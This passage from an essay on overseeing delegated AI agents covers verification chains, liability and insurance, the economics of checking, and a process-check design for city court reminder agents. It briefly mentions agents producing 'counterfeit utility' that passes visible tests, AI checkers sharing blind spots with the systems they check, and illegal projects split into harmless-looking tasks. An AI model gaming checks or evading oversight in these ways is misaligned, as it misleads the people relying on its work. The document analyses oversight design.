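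A regulator can't easily require every firm to use the same filter if firms differ too much for one to suit them all, or require a particular result if nobody can measure it cheaply. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studies an alternative in which the regulator requires each firm to plan how it will meet a public goal. In food safety, for example, a plant identifies the steps where contamination could occur, sets limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and records whether it has met them. An inspector can read the temperature log but can't test every meal, because testing a meal destroys it.

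Coglianese and Lazer conclude from case studies of food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection that this approach can be effective. It also demands a lot from regulators, who have to intervene at several stages of production and decide what "good management" means. Three years later, Coglianese and Nash (2006) found in *Management-Based Strategies* that empirical studies were still relatively few and that hardly anyone had tried to combine their results.

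#### Procedure without results

The standard objection is that people can follow every procedure and achieve nothing. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described how officials come to treat rules as ends in themselves.

Studies of surgical checklists disagree about how much they reduce deaths. Atul Gawande and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals in different countries introduced a short safety checklist. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found a much smaller drop, from 0.71% to 0.65%, when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, which could easily have been due to chance. Both studies compared periods before and after the change instead of assigning hospitals at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Completed checklists also don't distinguish a surgical team that discusses each item from one that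 ticks every box without looking up.

The trials at Penda's clinics are another warning, because AI Consult clearly improved clinicians' notes but did not detectably reduce treatment failures.

Process checks are much more convincing when someone has already measured what the process achieves. After New York's trial, a similar city that sends the same texts on the same days has good reason to expect a benefit, and it can check its log to see whether it is still sending them. This reasoning is weaker if an agent writes a new message for every resident, because the trial didn't test those messages.

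### When every part passes and the whole fails

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, the Google DeepMind paper, proposes dividing a job until someone can verify every part. A customer who can't judge a part could pay a human expert, a panel or a specialised AI system to audit it. Once the part passes, the customer would sign a record of who completed which task, when and to what specification. A smart contract would then release the payment, and the record would become part of the worker's reputation.

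The same procedure applies along a chain of agents. If agent A gives a job to B, and B gives part of it to C, B must check C's work and send the signed record to A. A checks B's own work and whether B checked C's work properly. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B, and B claims from C.

A customer who disagrees with a result can challenge it within a fixed period by putting up a bond. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of people or AI systems decides it. A mistake discovered after this period still hurts the worker's reputation, but the worker may no longer owe money. This could be a serious weakness for court reminders, because a resident may learn of a warrant only when the police stop her car a year later.

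Even perfect checks on each agent can miss a problem that the agents cause together. Suppose the city uses one agent to send reminders, another to collect fines and a third to survey residents about the court. Each sends a resident three accurate, polite texts in the same week. After nine texts, she blocks the number and never sees that the court has moved her hearing. All three agents have met their contracts, because nobody required a check on the total number of texts.

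*Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that someone could also hide an illegal project by dividing it into harmless-looking tasks, so that the harm shows only when the results are combined. For long chains of delegation, the paper proposes "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and get new authority from a person. This would give the city someone to sue for a subcontractor's mistake. It would help with the nine texts only if someone was responsible for the combined result, and that person would still have to think of counting them.

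### From the request to recovery

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research on agents published up to the end of August 2026. The evaluations they examined mostly tested whether an agent chose a plausible action or whether the final state was correct. They argue that safe delegation depends on a longer chain:

1. The agent understands the request correctly.
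2. The person who made the request has the authority to make it.
3. The rules permit each action at the moment the agent takes it.
4. The action has the immediate result that the agent assumed it would.
5. Someone observes the final state and any important side effects.
6. If something goes wrong, someone contains the damage or restores a safe state.

An agent's own explanation, however fluent, does not verify any of these steps. Zhu and Cai also want software to enforce the limits on an agent's authority, because ordinary language is too vague. "Handle my travel", for example, sets no spending limit and doesn't settle whether the agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket. A proper permission would specify the resources, the allowed operations, the maximum amount and an expiry date.

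Zhu and Cai propose widening an agent's scope only where there is evidence that it stays within its authority, that people can detect its failures and that it can recover safely. They call this "justified delegation". Under this rule, a highly capable agent may get less freedom than a weaker one if its actions are harder to verify. They present the rule as a heuristic and don't specify how much evidence is enough.

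If the agent sends 3,000 reminders without a wrong date, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. That might be good enough to extend the agent from one courtroom to the whole courthouse, but the city would have to decide. The same record would be very weak evidence that the agent could also reschedule hearings, which requires different permissions and allows different mistakes.

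If applied strictly, the rule holds agents to a higher standard than clerks, since cities let clerks talk to residents without evidence that this raises attendance. The difference seems reasonable, because a faulty agent can misinform everyone on the calendar in an afternoon, while a confused clerk misinforms a few people a day.

### What checking costs

Someone also has to pay for all this checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, present a model of an economy where agents can do more work than people can afford to check. An agent can safely take over task $i$ if

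$$c_A(i) < w \quad\text{and}\quad c_H(i) < B.$$

Here $c_A$ is the cost of having an agent do the task, $w$ is the cost of human labor, $c_H$ is the cost of having a person check the result, and $B$ is the most anyone would pay for the check, given what the task is worth. The verifiable share is the fraction of all tasks that meet both conditions.

The table applies this to five tasks at the court, with invented costs per case. To make the example more realistic, $w$ and $B$ vary by task.

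| Task | Clerk, $w$ | Agent, $c_A$ | Check, $c_H$ | Budget, $B$ | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a standard reminder | \$3 | \$0.10 | \$0.25 | \$1 | Yes |
| Answer a question about parking | \$5 | \$0.20 | \$1 | \$2 | Yes |
| Translate a message into Portuguese | \$20 | \$0.20 | \$8 | \$5 | No, the check costs too much |
| Investigate an excuse for an absence | \$40 | \$2 | \$35 | \$20 | No, the check costs too much |
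| Visit a resident who has no phone | \$30 | \$200 | \$5 | \$10 | No, the agent costs too much |

If all five tasks are equally common, 40% of the work can be verified. The clerks will keep visiting residents because the agent is too expensive to use for visits. The danger is that the city may use the agent for translations and excuses without checking its work, because it is so much cheaper than a clerk for those tasks.

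Catalini and colleagues expect firms throughout the economy to skip checks, because a firm that does so keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm. They use the term "counterfeit utility" for work that passes the visible tests and counts as output but isn't what people wanted. If agents get cheaper faster than checking does, such work could grow until the economy looks prosperous but produces little of real use.

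This prediction follows from the model's assumptions, not from data on how often firms skip checks. One is that human time and experience will continue to limit checking. AI systems can already do some checking cheaply, as Sauron does when it compares an agent's claims with its files. Catalini and colleagues reply that a checker similar to the system it checks will have the same blind spots. This happened with Claudius and its AI manager. A checker that relies on independent records is less vulnerable to this problem.

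In the model, the cost of checking a task also rises with the time it takes to learn the result. The effect of one reminder on one resident can never be known, so no budget is large enough to check it, and Catalini and colleagues accept that some tasks are impossible to verify at any price. A trial of the average effect may still be affordable. If it costs \$60,000 and the city sends 36,000 reminders a year, the trial costs \$1.67 per reminder in the first year, over the \$1 budget in the table. Spread over two years, it costs \$0.83 per reminder, as long as the agent doesn't change in that time.

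### Liability and insurance

Catalini and colleagues want governments to make those who use agents pay for the harm, through compulsory insurance or strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault. In the translation example, suppose one unchecked translation in 100 contains a mistake that costs a resident \$900, so the expected harm is \$9 per message. A city that expects to pay for only \$5 of this will skip the \$8 check, as in the table. If it has to pay for all the harm, the check is worthwhile as long as it catches at least nine mistakes in ten.

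Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that Catalini expects a shift from software as a service to "liability as a service", in which the most successful companies will be those that can take responsibility for what their agents do. To do this profitably, a company or its insurer must be able to estimate the losses those agents may cause.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives six conditions for an insurable risk. Losses should be random, largely independent of one another and limited in size. The insurer must be able to assess how likely and severe they are, the premium must be affordable, and the customer must not cause losses on purpose.

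A reminder with the wrong date can meet these conditions reasonably well, since it leaves a text message, a missed hearing and perhaps a claim. If a reminder is only less persuasive than it could have been, an insurer has nothing to count. The resident who stayed home doesn't know that different wording would have brought her to court. If she sued, she would have to prove it, just as the watchman's widow had to prove that treatment would have saved him.

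Some visible losses also never reach an insurer. If the agent's mistakes cost ten residents \$20,000 each but only two make a successful claim, the insurer sees losses of \$40,000 instead of \$200,000. A premium based on these claims would give the city only a fifth of the incentive it should have. Catalini and colleagues point out that nobody can profitably take on liability without a cheap way to check the work. Liability can therefore lead a city to pay for an expensive check, but only if one exists.

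#### What insurers offer now

Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where they found a public position, insurers claimed to cover the threat in 52.7% of cases, left it unclear in 27.5% and excluded it in 19.7%. These figures come from public statements, often marketing material, rather than from claims paid. Since 2018, the insurer Munich Re has backed performance guarantees with a policy that covers models whose accuracy declines as conditions change. Such a policy is possible because the seller and the customer can agree on how to measure accuracy.

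Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that insurers carry most of the risk from agents under older policies that don't mention AI, and don't charge for it. They doubt that past claims will be a good guide to future losses, because agents change too quickly, so they want insurers to test agents directly and share a database of incidents. They think insurers could offer cover worth billions of dollars by 2030, but Trout works for a company that sells such insurance, so the forecast calls for some caution. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly proposes using an agent's observed behavior, the setting where it works and the customer's exposure to estimate losses.

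Performance tests could help an insurer estimate how often the agent will send a wrong date, but not predict what residents will do. Shared records of real harm may be more useful. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to improve practices, helping to reduce deaths sharply.

Insurers also face the risk that many customers will make claims at once. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of deployments depend on three companies' models. A faulty update to one model could cause systems in hundreds of cities to send wrong dates on the same morning. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that covered such losses across many customers.

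### A process check for the court reminders

The city can examine four things without knowing whether any particular message worked:

| What to check | Evidence | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A signed order that lists the permitted cases and messages and has an expiry date, with matching limits in the software | The agent texts a witness or offers to move a hearing |
| Message log | A copy of every message, with the court calendar as it stood at the time, in a file the agent can't edit | A date in a message differs from the calendar |
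| Complaint channel | A phone line and a counter with human staff, and a record of every complaint and reply | A resident reports a wrong date and gets no answer before the hearing |
| Ability to stop | A regular drill in which a clerk halts all messages | Texts continue to go out after the order to stop |

Someone outside the clerk's office, such as a public defender, could audit the log by reading a random 200 of the 3,000 messages sent each month. If 1% of messages contain an error, the auditor has about an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance falls to about 18%, so the city also needs residents to report mistakes.

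Complaints can reveal problems that the log doesn't, such as a correct message that many people take for a scam. But problems can be common even when complaints are rare, because someone who thinks the text is a scam may delete it, and someone in jail because of a wrong date may have no easy way to call.

A stop button is useful only if somebody notices the need to press it, and in AISI's July test noticing took three days. Stopping the agent also doesn't correct the messages it has already sent, so the city would still need to contact everyone who got a wrong date and ask the court to withdraw any resulting warrants.

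Finally, the city should name a person who is responsible for the agent and let that person stop it without asking permission. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns of a "moral crumple zone", in which people with no real control over a system mainly serve to take the blame. A clerk who must approve 3,000 messages a month but can't switch off the agent would be in that position.
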